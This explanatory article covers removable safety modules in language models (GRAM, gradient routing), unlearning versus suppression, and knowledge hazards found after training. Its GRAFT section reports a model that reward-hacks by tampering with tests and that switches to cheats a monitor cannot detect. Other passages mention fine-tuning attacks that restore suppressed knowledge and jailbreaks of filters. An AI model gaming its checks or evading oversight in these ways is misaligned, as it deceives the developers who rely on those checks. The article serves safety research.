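# Modular safety architectures and dangerous capabilities discovered after training

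## What a removable module is and why the timing of discovery matters

A modular safety architecture is a way of building a language model so that each kind of dangerous knowledge on a developer's list is stored in its own removable set of parameters. The developer writes the list, trains the model once, and then deletes or switches off the knowledge that a given group of users should not have. For example, a vetted biosecurity laboratory could get a version with advanced virology, while the general public could get a version without it.

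Most of the knowledge in question is dual-use, meaning it can be used for both good and harm. Virology helps researchers make vaccines, and as Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* points out, it can also help someone design a deadly pathogen. Withholding this knowledge from everyone would prevent a model from helping with vaccines, but offering it to everyone would risk helping someone make a pathogen. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) proposed removable modules in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* as a way to avoid that choice.

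The weak point is that the list of dangerous abilities has to exist before training starts. If somebody recognises an ability as dangerous only after the model is finished, that ability (a late-discovered hazard) has no module of its own to delete. The developer's remaining options depend on how a language model stores what it has learned.

### How a language model stores what it learns

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, or parameters, which are adjustable numbers that start out random. Even small research models have tens of millions of them. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge body of text. The loss measures how bad each prediction was, and it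 is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next.

For each batch of text, the training program computes a gradient, which gives for every weight the direction and rate at which a small change would raise the loss. The program then moves each weight a little the other way. If θ stands for the weights, ℓ for the loss and η for a small step size, the simplest form of the update is

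θ ← θ − η∇ℓ.

In an ordinary model, every batch can change every weight, so what the model learns from a paper on influenza is stored in the same weights it uses for grammar and cooking. Because nothing in this procedure confines virology to particular weights, a developer cannot remove the subject from the finished model by deleting part of it.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of text, with the same kind of update. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, but an attacker who has the weights can use it too.

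Large language models use a design called the Transformer, a stack of similar blocks. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which processes each position separately through a wide row of artificial neurons. Roland and colleagues build their modules by adding small groups of extra neurons to every MLP layer, one group per dangerous category. They use gradient routing, which controls which parameters each piece of training data can update, to steer updates from virology text towards the virology group. The core is the set of shared parameters that hold general knowledge and stay active for everyone. To remove a module, the developer ablates it by setting its parameters or outputs to zero, so that it no longer contributes.

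One of their experiments will serve as the running example. They trained a model of 800 million parameters with four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code (the programming language Lisp, standing in for a niche or proprietary codebase). The core text was 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. Each dangerous category had only about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of that. A capability is the ability to perform a particular type of task, and a capability profile is the set of capabilities that one deployment is meant to have. Each of the four modules can be switched on or off, so a single training run gives 2⁴ = 16 profiles. The work is preliminary, and Anthropic, which collaborated on it, has not applied the method to any of its production models.

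### Where safeguards act

Removable modules are an alternative to several other safeguards. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* (Campbell, Herington and White, 2026) sorts protections for machine learning in chemistry by whether they act on the data, on the model, or at inference, when the model is in use. The same categories work for language models if model changes are split into those made during training and those made afterwards.

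Data filtering removes dangerous material from the training text, so the model is never trained on it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did this for biology with a keyword blocklist, and in one version a classifier then reviewed the flagged documents. Each filtered model has one fixed set of capabilities, so a developer who wants five capability profiles needs five training runs.

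Modules act inside the network while it trains. The dangerous text stays in the training data, and the developer controls where its effects accumulate.

Two further methods modify a model after it has been trained. Refusal training fine-tunes the model to decline harmful requests. Unlearning goes further and changes the weights so that the model loses chosen knowledge. A crude version applies the update above to the forbidden text with its sign flipped, which raises the loss on that text.

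Finally, run-time filters and access rules leave the model's weights unchanged. Run-time filters are separate classifiers or rules that check inputs and outputs while the model is in use, and access rules set who may use which model. A determined user may find a phrasing that gets past a filter (a jailbreak), and anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without one. Roland and colleagues note that access rules usually apply to whole models and whole accounts, so a user gets either everything the model can do or a model that is weaker in all areas.

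Ordering the safeguards by place also orders them by when a developer can apply them. Developers must identify a hazard before training to filter the training data or use modules, but they can add unlearning, refusal training and run-time filters in the week after they discover a dangerous capability. Unfortunately, these later safeguards tend to leave the knowledge in the weights.

### Removal and suppression

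When knowledge has been removed from a model, someone would have to teach it the subject again almost from nothing. When knowledge has only been suppressed, the model has stopped producing it, but it is still in the weights and a little training brings it back. A model could fail a virology exam in either case, so the result doesn't show whether the knowledge was removed or suppressed. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, ranks unlearning methods and places most gradient-based ones at the lowest level, "behavioral suppression".

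Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give removal an exact definition. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the answer, θ the weights after training, and U the unlearning procedure. The procedure has fully removed the fact if and only if

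I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In words: had the true answer been 1949, the weights after unlearning would not have been predictably different.

For a real model, researchers approximate this with a relearning test. They fine-tune the model on the removed subject and measure how fast the knowledge returns. Without a baseline, nobody can say whether a hundred training steps is fast or slow.

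One remedy is to run the same test on a model that never saw the material. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained models of 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried several ways of removing biology. They then fine-tuned each model on an equal mix of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything. The model treated with RMU, a well-known unlearning method that disturbs the model's internal activity on harmful prompts, needed 50 steps. A strictly filtered model, whose training text had also lost medicine, chemistry and environmental science, needed 350. Their own method, which confines biology to dedicated parameters and then zeroes them, also needed 350. By this measure, zeroing those parameters removes biology about as thoroughly as never training on it, at least in a small model and with biology as a harmless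 stand-in for a dangerous subject.

Deeb and Roger found another way around the baseline problem. They made a model unlearn a set of independent facts, retrained it on four fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. The retraining facts contain no hints about the test facts, so any knowledge that returns must have been in the weights all along. For facts learned in pretraining, at least 88% of the original accuracy came back with every unlearning method they tried. Unlearning therefore seems to have hidden most of this knowledge rather than removed it.

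 Put plainly, the methods had hidden most of those facts and removed few of them.

Suppressed knowledge can be easy to restore. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a secret that researchers had edited out of a model's behaviour returned after one to three training steps on the secret itself, but not after fifty steps on unrelated material. In most of the unlearned models covered by *Erase or Hide?* (2025), however, even harmless retraining restored some of the target knowledge. A developer who plans to keep fine-tuning a model should probably assume that any further training could restore what was suppressed.

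How well removal holds up depends on how much fine-tuning an attacker can do. Roland and colleagues used about half a million tokens per category in their relearning test, and they expect that with much more data even a filtered model would partly recover the capability. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models, with 6.9 billion parameters, showed substantial resistance through 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on biothreat-related text, whereas earlier safeguards failed within several hundred steps. The same models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so removal is a real obstacle only to attackers who do not already have that information.

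### The fifth ability

Suppose testers find a fifth dangerous ability in the four-module model some weeks after training. They switch off the modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code, but the ability remains. How serious this is depends a good deal on what the ability consists of, so it helps to consider two cases.

In the first version, the fifth ability is toxicology. This is a knowledge hazard because it rests on an identifiable body of text, the papers and databases that record which substances harm people and at what dose. Campbell and colleagues describe why scientists want such data in the open: good toxicity predictions keep harmful compounds out of medicines. The same predictions can also be used to find harmful compounds. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* describes how a group changed the scoring of a drug-design model to reward predicted toxicity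 instead of penalising it. In under six hours, the model produced tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules, including known chemical-warfare agents. Nobody synthesised or tested any of them, so the episode shows how easy it was to redirect the model, but not how poisonous the new structures would be.

If the developer had thought of toxicology before training, a fifth module would probably have been no harder to build than the virology one. Instead, the model trained on the toxicology papers as ordinary scientific text, and most of what it learned from them is in the core.

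In the second version, the fifth ability is breaking cryptographic schemes, the mathematical methods that keep data private and prove who sent it. This is a skill hazard, meaning it arises from general abilities such as mathematics and coding. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) describes code-breaking as a combination of mathematical reasoning and cybersecurity. The researchers gave five models a set of 49 schemes with known practical attacks. The weakest model broke 32 of them and the strongest broke 42. The models may have memorized some of the published attacks, so the researchers read the records of the successful attempts. In many cases the models had found a different attack or a variant of the published one. Two models also independently found a full key-recovery attack on a scheme called SpoC. As far as the researchers know, nobody had reported this attack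 before.

Apparently no document contained that attack, so there was none for a filter to catch. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) attributes results of this kind to the same capabilities that let models do research mathematics. It also reports that within a single year, models went from failing at the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that expert reviewers had missed. The example is plausible, since in December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that tests of unreleased models had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet, and that the companies were increasing their safeguards in response.

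A code-breaking module would contain published attacks, some of which might already be lost by switching off the cybersecurity module. But code-breaking also uses algebra, probability theory and programming, which belong to the core, where thousands of harmless tasks depend on them. Roland and colleagues list such entangled capabilities first among the limitations of their method, and warn that clean separation may be impossible by any method when a dangerous capability overlaps heavily with wanted ones. It is also harder to measure whether a skill has been removed. Deeb and Roger had to drop skill-based questions from a benchmark of hazardous knowledge because their test needs facts that can't be inferred from one another. Code-breaking may pose the same problem, since practice on one cipher may well help with the next.

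The two kinds of hazard overlap. When Campbell and colleagues left the sensitive data out of models that predict the properties of molecules, the models could still extrapolate into the omitted region, so some of what looks like chemical knowledge is inference from related facts. And code-breaking, like chemistry, has a published literature. Still, the two hazards differ enough to change which remedies make sense. A developer can at least collect the toxicology papers and retrain without them, or apply an unlearning method to them, but it is not obvious what to collect for code-breaking. Every response to a late discovery therefore has to be tested against both kinds of hazard, starting with what a module contains and how it came to contain it.

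## How modules are built into a model during training

To store virology in separate parameters, a developer has to control which parameters each piece of text changes during training. The simplest way is to give every subject its own part of the network. *DEMix Layers* (Gururangan et al., 2021) describes a forerunner of today's modules. It replaced the MLP layers of a Transformer with sets of parallel MLPs, called experts, and assigned one expert to each domain of text, so medical text, for instance, would pass through a different expert from legal text. A developer can add an expert for a new domain, mix several for unfamiliar text, or remove one to restrict an unwanted domain.

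DEMix needs a domain label for the training text. It also has no large MLP shared across all domains, so each expert has to learn basic language from its own domain. The few domains Gururangan and colleagues studied had enough text for this, but dangerous subjects have much less. In the running example, virology was 0.25% of the training text, and an expert trained on so little will struggle to learn English, let alone virology.

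### Routing the gradient

Later methods let all text use the shared parts of the network and restrict only what the text can change. This is possible because the model first turns a batch of text into predictions (the forward pass), and the training program then works back from the loss, layer by layer, to compute the gradient (the backward pass).

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, left the forward pass alone and changed the backward pass. Let v be a point in the network, such as the output of one neuron, and let u stand for each of the points that v feeds into. Ordinary training finds the effect of v on the loss L by adding up its effects through every u. Gradient routing multiplies each term by a weight α, which the developer chooses for each piece of training text:

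∂L/∂v = Σᵤ α(v,u) · ∂L/∂u · ∂u/∂v.

If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. If α is 0 on some connection, no learning signal passes back through it for that text.

Cloud and colleagues used this in a procedure called Expand, Route, Ablate. They added new neurons to a model, routed the unwanted text to them during training, and deleted them afterwards. They first tried it on a 28-million-parameter model trained to write children's stories, where the unwanted text was stories about trees and forests, which made up a fifth of the data. In a larger model, with 700 million parameters, the unwanted text was about virology, and they routed only 20 tokens, including "virus", "vaccine" and "PCR", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers.

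Deleting those neurons damaged the whole model, raising the loss by 1.69 on biology text related to weapons and by 1.94 on ordinary web pages. The researchers then repaired the model with 32 steps of fine-tuning on web text and tried to restore its knowledge of virology by training on two biology documents. The loss was still 0.18 above its original value on the biology text, but only 0.03 above it on web text. So the deletion did more lasting damage to virology than to the rest, but the model had also come to depend on neurons it was supposed to work without.

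### Training the model to work without the module

That dependence matters because most people would use the ablated model. Shilov and colleagues addressed it with Selective GradienT Masking (SGTM), the method behind the biology-removal result described earlier. In each block of their Wikipedia model, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads (parallel units of the attention part) and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology.

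On articles labelled as biology, the whole model made the predictions, but the program set the gradients of all unreserved weights to zero before the update, so only the reserved weights changed. On a random tenth of the other articles, the program switched the reserved weights off during the forward pass, which trained the rest of the model to make predictions without them. The program trained the whole model on the remaining articles in the ordinary way.

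SGTM zeroes the gradients of weights, whereas the 2024 method blocked the signal at the neurons. Blocking the signal there also alters the gradients of earlier layers, and the weights that carry a neuron's output onwards still learn from the unwanted text. In Shilov and colleagues' comparison, a model trained with the 2024 method finished at about the level a filtered model had reached after a fifth of its training. SGTM reduced performance far less. On general subjects such as history and geography, its final loss matched that of an ordinary model trained with 5 to 6% less compute.

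The compute penalty was larger for neighbouring subjects, at 38% for medicine, chemistry and environmental science together. On these subjects, a filter that dropped only the biology articles had a penalty of 7%, and one that also dropped the neighbouring articles had a penalty of 67%.

Access control also requires a version with biology switched on for vetted laboratories, but in the standard SGTM set-up that version was bad at biology. It did about as well as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute, probably because so few weights were free to learn the subject. Shilov and colleagues tried a looser set-up, with 256 reserved neurons and some shared weights that biology text could update. Before ablation, the compute penalty on biology fell from 85% to 30%. After ablation it was 88%, compared with 95% for filtering. Strict isolation makes removal more complete but the switched-on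 version less useful.

### A training step in GRAM

Roland and colleagues made this trade-off adjustable in their method, Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM). Each group of extra neurons is a small MLP that works beside a large core MLP. In the 800-million-parameter model, the core MLP is 6,400 neurons wide and each module is 640 wide. Across all 24 layers, one module has about 49 million parameters.

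Write h_in for the input to such a layer, E₁ for the core MLP, and E₂ to E₅ for the modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. The output is

h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + m₃E₃(h_in) + m₄E₄(h_in) + m₅E₅(h_in),

where each m is 0 or 1. The core MLP has no switch because it is always on. For the general public, the developer sets all four switches to 0. For the biosecurity laboratory, m₂ is 1 and the others are 0. Intermediate values work too: when the researchers turned a single module up gradually, performance on its subject rose steadily while performance on general text stayed level. A developer could therefore grant partial access.

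Mixture-of-experts language models also have several MLPs, called experts, in each layer. Most of these models learn which expert should handle each token. In GRAM, the label of the training batch instead determines the switches during training, and the developer sets them afterwards.

If the next batch is general text, such as web pages about cooking, the program updates the core and usually leaves all four modules off. With a probability called core robustness, it also turns on one module at random, such as the nuclear physics module, and updates it together with the core. Core robustness was 0.2 in this model, so this happened for about one general batch in five.

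If the next batch is virology papers, the core and the virology module are active and the other three modules are off. Since the core already handles grammar and general science, the virology module only has to add what the core lacks. Small domains in DEMix could not get this advantage. The program always updates the virology module, but it updates the core only with a probability called auxiliary spread. "Core" here includes the core MLP, the attention parts and all other shared weights.

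Auxiliary spread was 0.5 in this model, so about half of the virology batches also changed the general weights (the core). Some virology was therefore bound to reach the core even if every label was correct. Anthropic's short account simplifies this by describing the general weights as frozen while the model learns from virology text.

### Measuring removal in units of compute

To find out how much this matters, the researchers needed a measure that works for subjects of different difficulty. Raw loss is awkward, because a model improves quickly at the start of training and very slowly near the end. A small difference in loss can therefore stand for a large difference in training. Roland and colleagues convert loss into compute instead. They train an ordinary baseline model of the same size on all the data and record its loss on each subject as training proceeds. They then fit a curve,

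L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α),

where s is the number of training steps and A, s₀ and α are constants for that subject. Running the curve backwards gives the number of steps at which the baseline reached any given loss. The compute ratio of another model is

CR = (steps the baseline needed to reach that model's loss) ÷ (steps the baseline needed to reach its own final loss).

In an example with invented numbers, a baseline trains for 20,000 steps, and its loss on virology papers after s steps is 8 × s^(−0.1), so its final loss is 2.97. A GRAM model with its virology module off has a loss of 3.18 on the same papers, which is only 7% higher. But the baseline reached 3.18 at step 10,000, so the compute ratio is 10,000 ÷ 20,000 = 0.5.

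The developer wants a ratio of at least 1 on a retained subject and ideally 0 on a removed one. But a model that is good at English is unlikely to get near 0 on virology papers, because much of the baseline's early progress on them came from learning English. For the same reason, a ratio of 0.5 does not mean that the model has learned half of virology.

The researchers used this measure to test the two probabilities on a small model trained on children's stories, with story topics in place of dangerous subjects. When they raised auxiliary spread from 0 to 1, the ratio rose from 0.88 to 1.04 on retained topics and from 0.90 to 0.97 on general stories. But it also rose on removed topics, from 0.69 to 0.89. When the core learns more from a topic, the whole model improves, but less of what it learned about that topic can be deleted.

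Core robustness affects how well the core performs with modules on or off. At 0, the core scored 0.98 on general stories with no module on but only 0.87 with one on, because the modules had never trained on general text and interfered with it. At values from 0.4 to 0.8, it scored about 0.93 in both cases. At 1, the core always trained with a module on and became dependent on one, so its score fell to 0.79 with every module off. Raising core robustness also lowered the score on retained topics from 1.05 to 0.92. Roland and colleagues prefer moderate values for both probabilities.

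### How closely GRAM matches filtering

The main experiment on children's stories used two million synthetic stories on 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters and deadlines, each had a module, and the other 44 formed the core data. The model had 26 million parameters. For comparison, Roland and colleagues trained five filtered models, one on the core topics alone and four on the core topics plus one extra topic each.

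The single GRAM model came close to all five. Its compute ratio was 0.95 on retained topics, against 0.96 for filtering, 0.94 against 0.96 on general stories, and 0.77 against 0.78 on removed topics. DEMix's ratio was only 0.18 on retained topics and 0.25 on general stories, which shows how much the shared core contributes when topics are small. The generated stories also changed as intended. Given an opening about a strange whirring noise outside a man's home, the model continued with a small glowing alien when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

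Story topics are easy to label and don't need to be kept secret, so the 800-million-parameter model was a more realistic test. Its virology text came from a repository of biomedical papers, and its cybersecurity text was research papers on security, cryptography, networking and operating systems. The core data also included general scientific papers in the same format, so that a module could not score well just by learning what a paper looks like. The table averages compute ratios over five capability profiles: the core alone, and the core with each single module.

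| Method | General text | Retained subjects | Removed subjects | Removed subjects after fine-tuning on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering (five models) | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM (one model) | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| LoRA adapters on a filtered model | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

GRAM removed the subjects almost as completely as filtering did, and the removal was nearly as hard to reverse with a small amount of fine-tuning. GRAM did better than filtering on retained subjects. Roland and colleagues suggest that learning one subject helps with the others, since GRAM trains on all four and each filtered model trains on at most one. However, the GRAM run also drew dual-use batches three or four times as often as normal, to make up for a weakness in how the program combined its updates, so the results on retained subjects are not directly comparable.

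The compute ratio varied widely between subjects, which the averages do not show. With only the virology module on, it was 0.07 for Lisp, 0.65 for nuclear physics, and 0.76 for cybersecurity. So a model without its cybersecurity module predicted cybersecurity papers as well as the baseline did three quarters of the way through training. Leakage into the core cannot explain much of this, because the shared model in the LoRA comparison never trained on cybersecurity text and still scored 0.72 on cybersecurity with only the virology adapter on.

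The better explanation is probably how much each subject overlaps with other text. A model can hardly learn Lisp's unusual syntax elsewhere, whereas a paper on network security consists mostly of scientific English and general computing. Roland and colleagues examined a few example sentences token by token and found that ablating a module mainly raised the loss on specialist words such as "viral" or "fission", and barely changed it on function words. The cybersecurity module therefore seems to hold the specialist part of the subject, and the rest remains in the core under either method.

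### Larger models

Seven models, ranging from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, used the same four subjects. The amount of core text grew with model size, from about one billion tokens to 99 billion, and the dual-use text stayed at 1% of the core. Each comparison kept the core and virology and removed the other three subjects.

Removal became more effective as the models grew. In the figures Roland and colleagues published with the paper, GRAM's compute ratio on the removed subjects fell from 0.70 in the smallest model to 0.42 in the largest, and filtering's fell from 0.67 to 0.42. GRAM's ratio on general text stayed between 0.90 and 0.96. The researchers think small models gain mostly from general language structure, which any text can teach, while larger models also learn details that only the specialist papers contain. Deleting or withholding those papers would therefore weaken a larger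 model more.

This is encouraging, but compute ratios compare each model with a baseline of its own size. Roland and colleagues point out that, in absolute terms, the bigger models are still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. A developer who wants to keep the virology ability available to users below a fixed level cannot assume that this ability falls as models grow.

Resistance to relearning also improved with size. After fine-tuning on the removed subjects, the smallest GRAM model was slightly better at them than its baseline (1.09), whereas the largest reached only 0.45. This is partly because the attack used half a million tokens at every model size, which is about a fifth of the smallest baseline's training data on each subject but only about 0.2% of the largest's. A serious attacker might use more data.

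The largest model's compute ratio of 1.51 on retained virology is misleading. It is far above the trend because Roland and colleagues changed how the program collects gradients before each update. In most of the smaller GRAM runs, all the text collected for one update followed the same routing. The 5-billion-parameter run mixed different kinds of text and kept their gradients separate, which strengthened the modules. The researchers also kept the extra sampling of dual-use text, although it was no longer necessary. In a single comparison at 200 million parameters, the new procedure alone raised retention from 0.75 to 1.11 and hardly changed removal. This supports the explanation and suggests that GRAM works better than some of the earlier runs indicated. The two largest sizes had only one training run each, so nobody knows how much their results would vary between runs.

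### Why not just add adapters?

LoRA adapters, already a familiar tool, do about as well as GRAM in the table. *LoRA* (Hu et al., 2021) proposed them as an efficient way to fine-tune large models. The developer freezes the finished model's weights and trains a small addition to them. If W is a frozen weight matrix, the layer uses W + BA, where B and A are narrow trained matrices with far fewer numbers than W. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, this cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000.

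To use LoRA for access control, Roland and colleagues first trained a model on the core data alone. They then froze it and trained one adapter per dangerous subject, each as large as a GRAM module. Removing an adapter leaves a model that has never seen the subject, which may be why LoRA's removal scores are slightly better than GRAM's. The researchers warn that the conditions suited LoRA, because each subject had little text and the adapters trained on it only briefly. Adapters may lack the capacity for larger subjects.

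Turning on several modules at once lowered LoRA's compute ratio much more than GRAM's. On virology, GRAM's ratio fell from 0.99 with only the virology module active to 0.95 with all four active, while LoRA's fell from 0.95 to 0.78. On general text, GRAM's fell from 0.96 to 0.90 and LoRA's from 0.95 to 0.76. The claim that one training run yields sixteen profiles depends on the modules working in any combination. The results for this model cover six of the sixteen: the core alone, each module by itself, and all four together.

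Roland and colleagues have no clear explanation for GRAM's advantage. The shape of the modules does not seem to be the reason. In models of 100 million parameters, they built GRAM with LoRA-style matrices and the adapter version with small MLPs, and the results still depended on the training method. A plausible explanation is that GRAM's core keeps changing as modules are switched on and off, so the core and modules adjust to each other, while a LoRA adapter trains on top of a fixed model. But GRAM, like the adapters, never trained with more than one module active, so its success with four surprised the researchers.

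GRAM also did better when half of the training text had no labels, because the module matching a text's subject tends to do most of the learning from it even without a label, an effect called absorption. This result does not show how much absorption can help with a subject that has no module.

### From a test model to a product

All of these results measure how well a model predicts text. A model with lower loss usually does better on practical tasks, but Roland and colleagues did not test whether a model without its virology module gives worse help to someone planning an experiment. They also did not test GRAM above 5 billion parameters or in a production training pipeline, and they expect adding it to one to take considerable work. Anthropic has said it is not sure it will ever use GRAM in a production model.

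Roland and colleagues have not tested how training after pretraining affects the modules, and say only that it could strengthen or erode their separation from the core. Developers usually put a pretrained model through instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on examples of requests and good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. Both stages change the weights again. If the modules are on during these stages, knowledge could spread from them into the core. If they are off, the core could change so much that the modules no longer fit it.

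*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) fills a small part of this gap by applying gradient routing during reinforcement learning. The method, called GRAFT, adds two small adapters to a finished model and freezes everything else. One adapter is for wanted behaviour and the other is for reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the developer did not intend. A monitor checks each attempt at a task. If the monitor flags the attempt as a hack, the program updates only the reward-hacking adapter. Otherwise, it updates both. After training, the developer deletes the reward-hacking adapter.

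In one experiment, a model with 8 billion parameters solved arithmetic puzzles by filling in a short program, and could cheat by tampering with the test or the puzzle. The monitor detected only one kind of cheating, replacing the test with one that always passes. When the researchers penalised flagged attempts in the usual way, the model stopped doing that and instead removed one of the puzzle's rules from the test in about 26% of attempts. With GRAFT, the model used the detectable cheat in up to 38% of attempts while both adapters were active. After the researchers deleted the reward-hacking adapter, the model hardly cheated, and the share of puzzles it solved honestly was about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

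Ward and colleagues also report that GRAFT can put useful skills in the adapter that the developer later deletes, because unflagged attempts update both adapters. Hacks that the monitor misses can also survive if they have too little in common with the hacks it catches. Another experiment, which used ordinary fine-tuning on a model with 32 billion parameters, ran each method only once.

GRAFT shows that gradient routing can work during reinforcement learning, and in a larger model than any that Roland and colleagues trained. It leaves Roland and colleagues' question open, because Ward and colleagues did not start from a model with GRAM modules, and they were trying to remove a habit rather than knowledge of a dangerous subject. It also helps little with the toxicology example, because deleting a GRAFT adapter removes only what the model learned while the adapter was in place. What the model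 learned from toxicology papers during pretraining would already be in the frozen weights.

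## Why the categories must be chosen before training

A developer who uses GRAM can decide which modules a customer gets when that customer signs up. But before training starts, the developer has to fix the categories, the labels that tie text to them, the number and size of the modules, and the routing rules.

In the running example, Roland and colleagues attached labels to whole datasets. A paper counted as cybersecurity because of its subject heading in an online archive, whether or not it was dangerous. They gave every module the same width and set in advance how often the program would draw text from each dataset and how often that text could change the core. These settings shape the weights from the first update on.

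Labelling the toxicology papers a week after training would come too late, because of the way updates accumulate. After T steps of the simple update rule, the weights are

θ_T = θ₀ − η Σₜ ∇ℓ(xₜ; θₜ),

where xₜ is the batch at step t, θₜ stands for the weights at that step, and the sum runs over all T steps. Even a developer who had stored every term could not simply add the toxicology terms back. Each gradient depends on the weights at the time, so an early batch of toxicology changed every gradient after it, including those from batches on medicine or cooking.

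Routing avoids most of this by sending a subject's updates to separate weights during training. *Selective modularity*, a research agenda for gradient routing, states that a concept must be labeled when the model learns it. Routing can do less during fine-tuning because most of the model's internal structure has already settled by then, although it can still send new learning to an added module.

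### Where the lists come from

Researchers have mostly used categories that someone else had already applied to the text. For SGTM, Shilov and colleagues used Wikipedia's classification service, which has 64 topics under four headings (culture, geography, history and society, and STEM). They kept only the highest-scoring topic for each article. An article on nerve agents could plausibly count as chemistry, medicine or biology, but it would have gone to the reserved weights only if biology scored highest. The service is meant to organise an encyclopaedia, so it sorts articles by school subject rather than by danger.

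Roland and colleagues picked their four realistic domains themselves, and for the children's stories they took the first four topics in alphabetical order. That is a reasonable way to test a mechanism, but it doesn't establish how a developer should choose categories.

In *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, Nardo (2025) suggests fifteen categories. The list begins with weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and manipulation, but ten of the categories concern AI systems and the company that runs them, including the model's own training process, the methods for monitoring it, and the knowledge that it is an AI. Nardo would also like documents to carry a standard marker for each category, plus a sentence on what is dangerous in them and why. These descriptions could help with late discoveries, because a developer could use them to re-sort documents under a new category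 before the next training run, but they would cover only dangers that people had noticed when writing them.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes a different kind of list, in which each category is tied to a check on the user. In its example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge is open to everyone, protocols for CRISPR gene editing require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. Domain experts would draw up the categories, starting from existing schemes such as laboratory biosafety levels. Those schemes mostly classify whole organisms or compounds, so the experts would have to break each of these into smaller pieces of knowledge.

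AI companies also publish lists of dangers in their safety frameworks. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four capability thresholds:

- helping people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons that are already known
- replacing the scarce experts whom a team would need to develop new ones
- having enough access and autonomy to carry out serious sabotage
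- automating research and development in key fields, above all AI itself

This list would be hard to turn into modules. A developer can collect virology papers, but no obvious body of text corresponds to sabotage or automated research, which are closer to skill hazards. The two weapons thresholds differ in how much help the model gives rather than in subject, so one module would probably have to cover both. None of the four thresholds is specifically about cyberattacks or code-breaking. Anthropic limits this policy to catastrophic risks and deals with other concerns separately.

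The list also keeps changing. Under the February 2026 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes. The board approves them in consultation with the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company publishes the new version by the date it takes effect.

In October 2024, Anthropic added a threshold for AI that significantly speeds up AI development and downgraded autonomous replication to a checkpoint that only prompts further testing and preparation. Anthropic (2026) records later changes in a public log. In March 2025, the company added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes and split the one for AI research in two. In May 2026, it revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which covered damage far beyond that of COVID-19 in the February text and covers events comparable to COVID-19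 or worse in the July text.

The policy had nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Each revision applies from a set date, but a finished model keeps the modules it started with. Omitting a category is a worse mistake than including a harmless one, because the developer can leave a harmless category's module switched on for everyone but has no module to switch off for a category that was left out.

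### The argument from a fixed list

The reasoning behind that last claim has four steps:

1. A module holds what the training program routed to it.
2. The program routes no text to a module on account of an unlisted ability, so the core learns that ability, perhaps with small parts of it spread over the modules.
3. Nobody can delete the core without destroying the model.
4. Switching off every module therefore leaves the unlisted ability largely intact.

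The claim about what a module holds is roughly right. In GRAM, the core learns some virology and the virology module sees a little general text, but ablating the module still mainly affects specialist words. The claim about the core is hardly in doubt, because the core contains the attention parts and has MLPs ten times as wide as a module.

Where an unlisted ability ends up depends on which parts of the model are updated on the relevant text. In the 800-million-parameter model, toxicology papers would have counted as general text. With core robustness at 0.2, about 80% of toxicology batches would have updated only the core. The other 20% would have updated the core and one of the four modules, chosen at random. Each module would therefore have learned from only about 5% of the toxicology batches, while the core would have learned from all of them.

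The experiment on children's stories supports this, although Roland and colleagues did not design it to test this point. With moderate core robustness and all four modules off, the model still had a compute ratio of about 0.93 on the 44 topics that had no module. If someone had later decided that one of those topics was dangerous, deleting every module would probably have made little difference to the model's performance on it. However, the figure is an average, so performance could have dropped more on a topic that closely resembled one with a module.

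### Text that nobody labelled

Absorption could weaken the argument that the categories must be chosen before training. If a module learns from related text that was not assigned to it, it might also learn part of an ability that nobody listed.

According to Cloud and colleagues, who proposed the idea, labelled text first builds features in the module, meaning internal patterns that help with prediction. When unlabelled text on the same subject arrives, they say, these features already help predict it, so the error is smaller and the rest of the network has less to learn.

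The usual loss function shows why. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, and let z be the score that the model converts into that probability. The loss is −log p, and its gradient with respect to the score is

∂ℓ/∂z = p − 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the core alone would give the right virology term a probability of 0.2. The learning signal then has size 0.8. If the virology module is active and raises the probability to 0.95, the signal shrinks to 0.05, a sixteenth as large, and the core learns little about the term.

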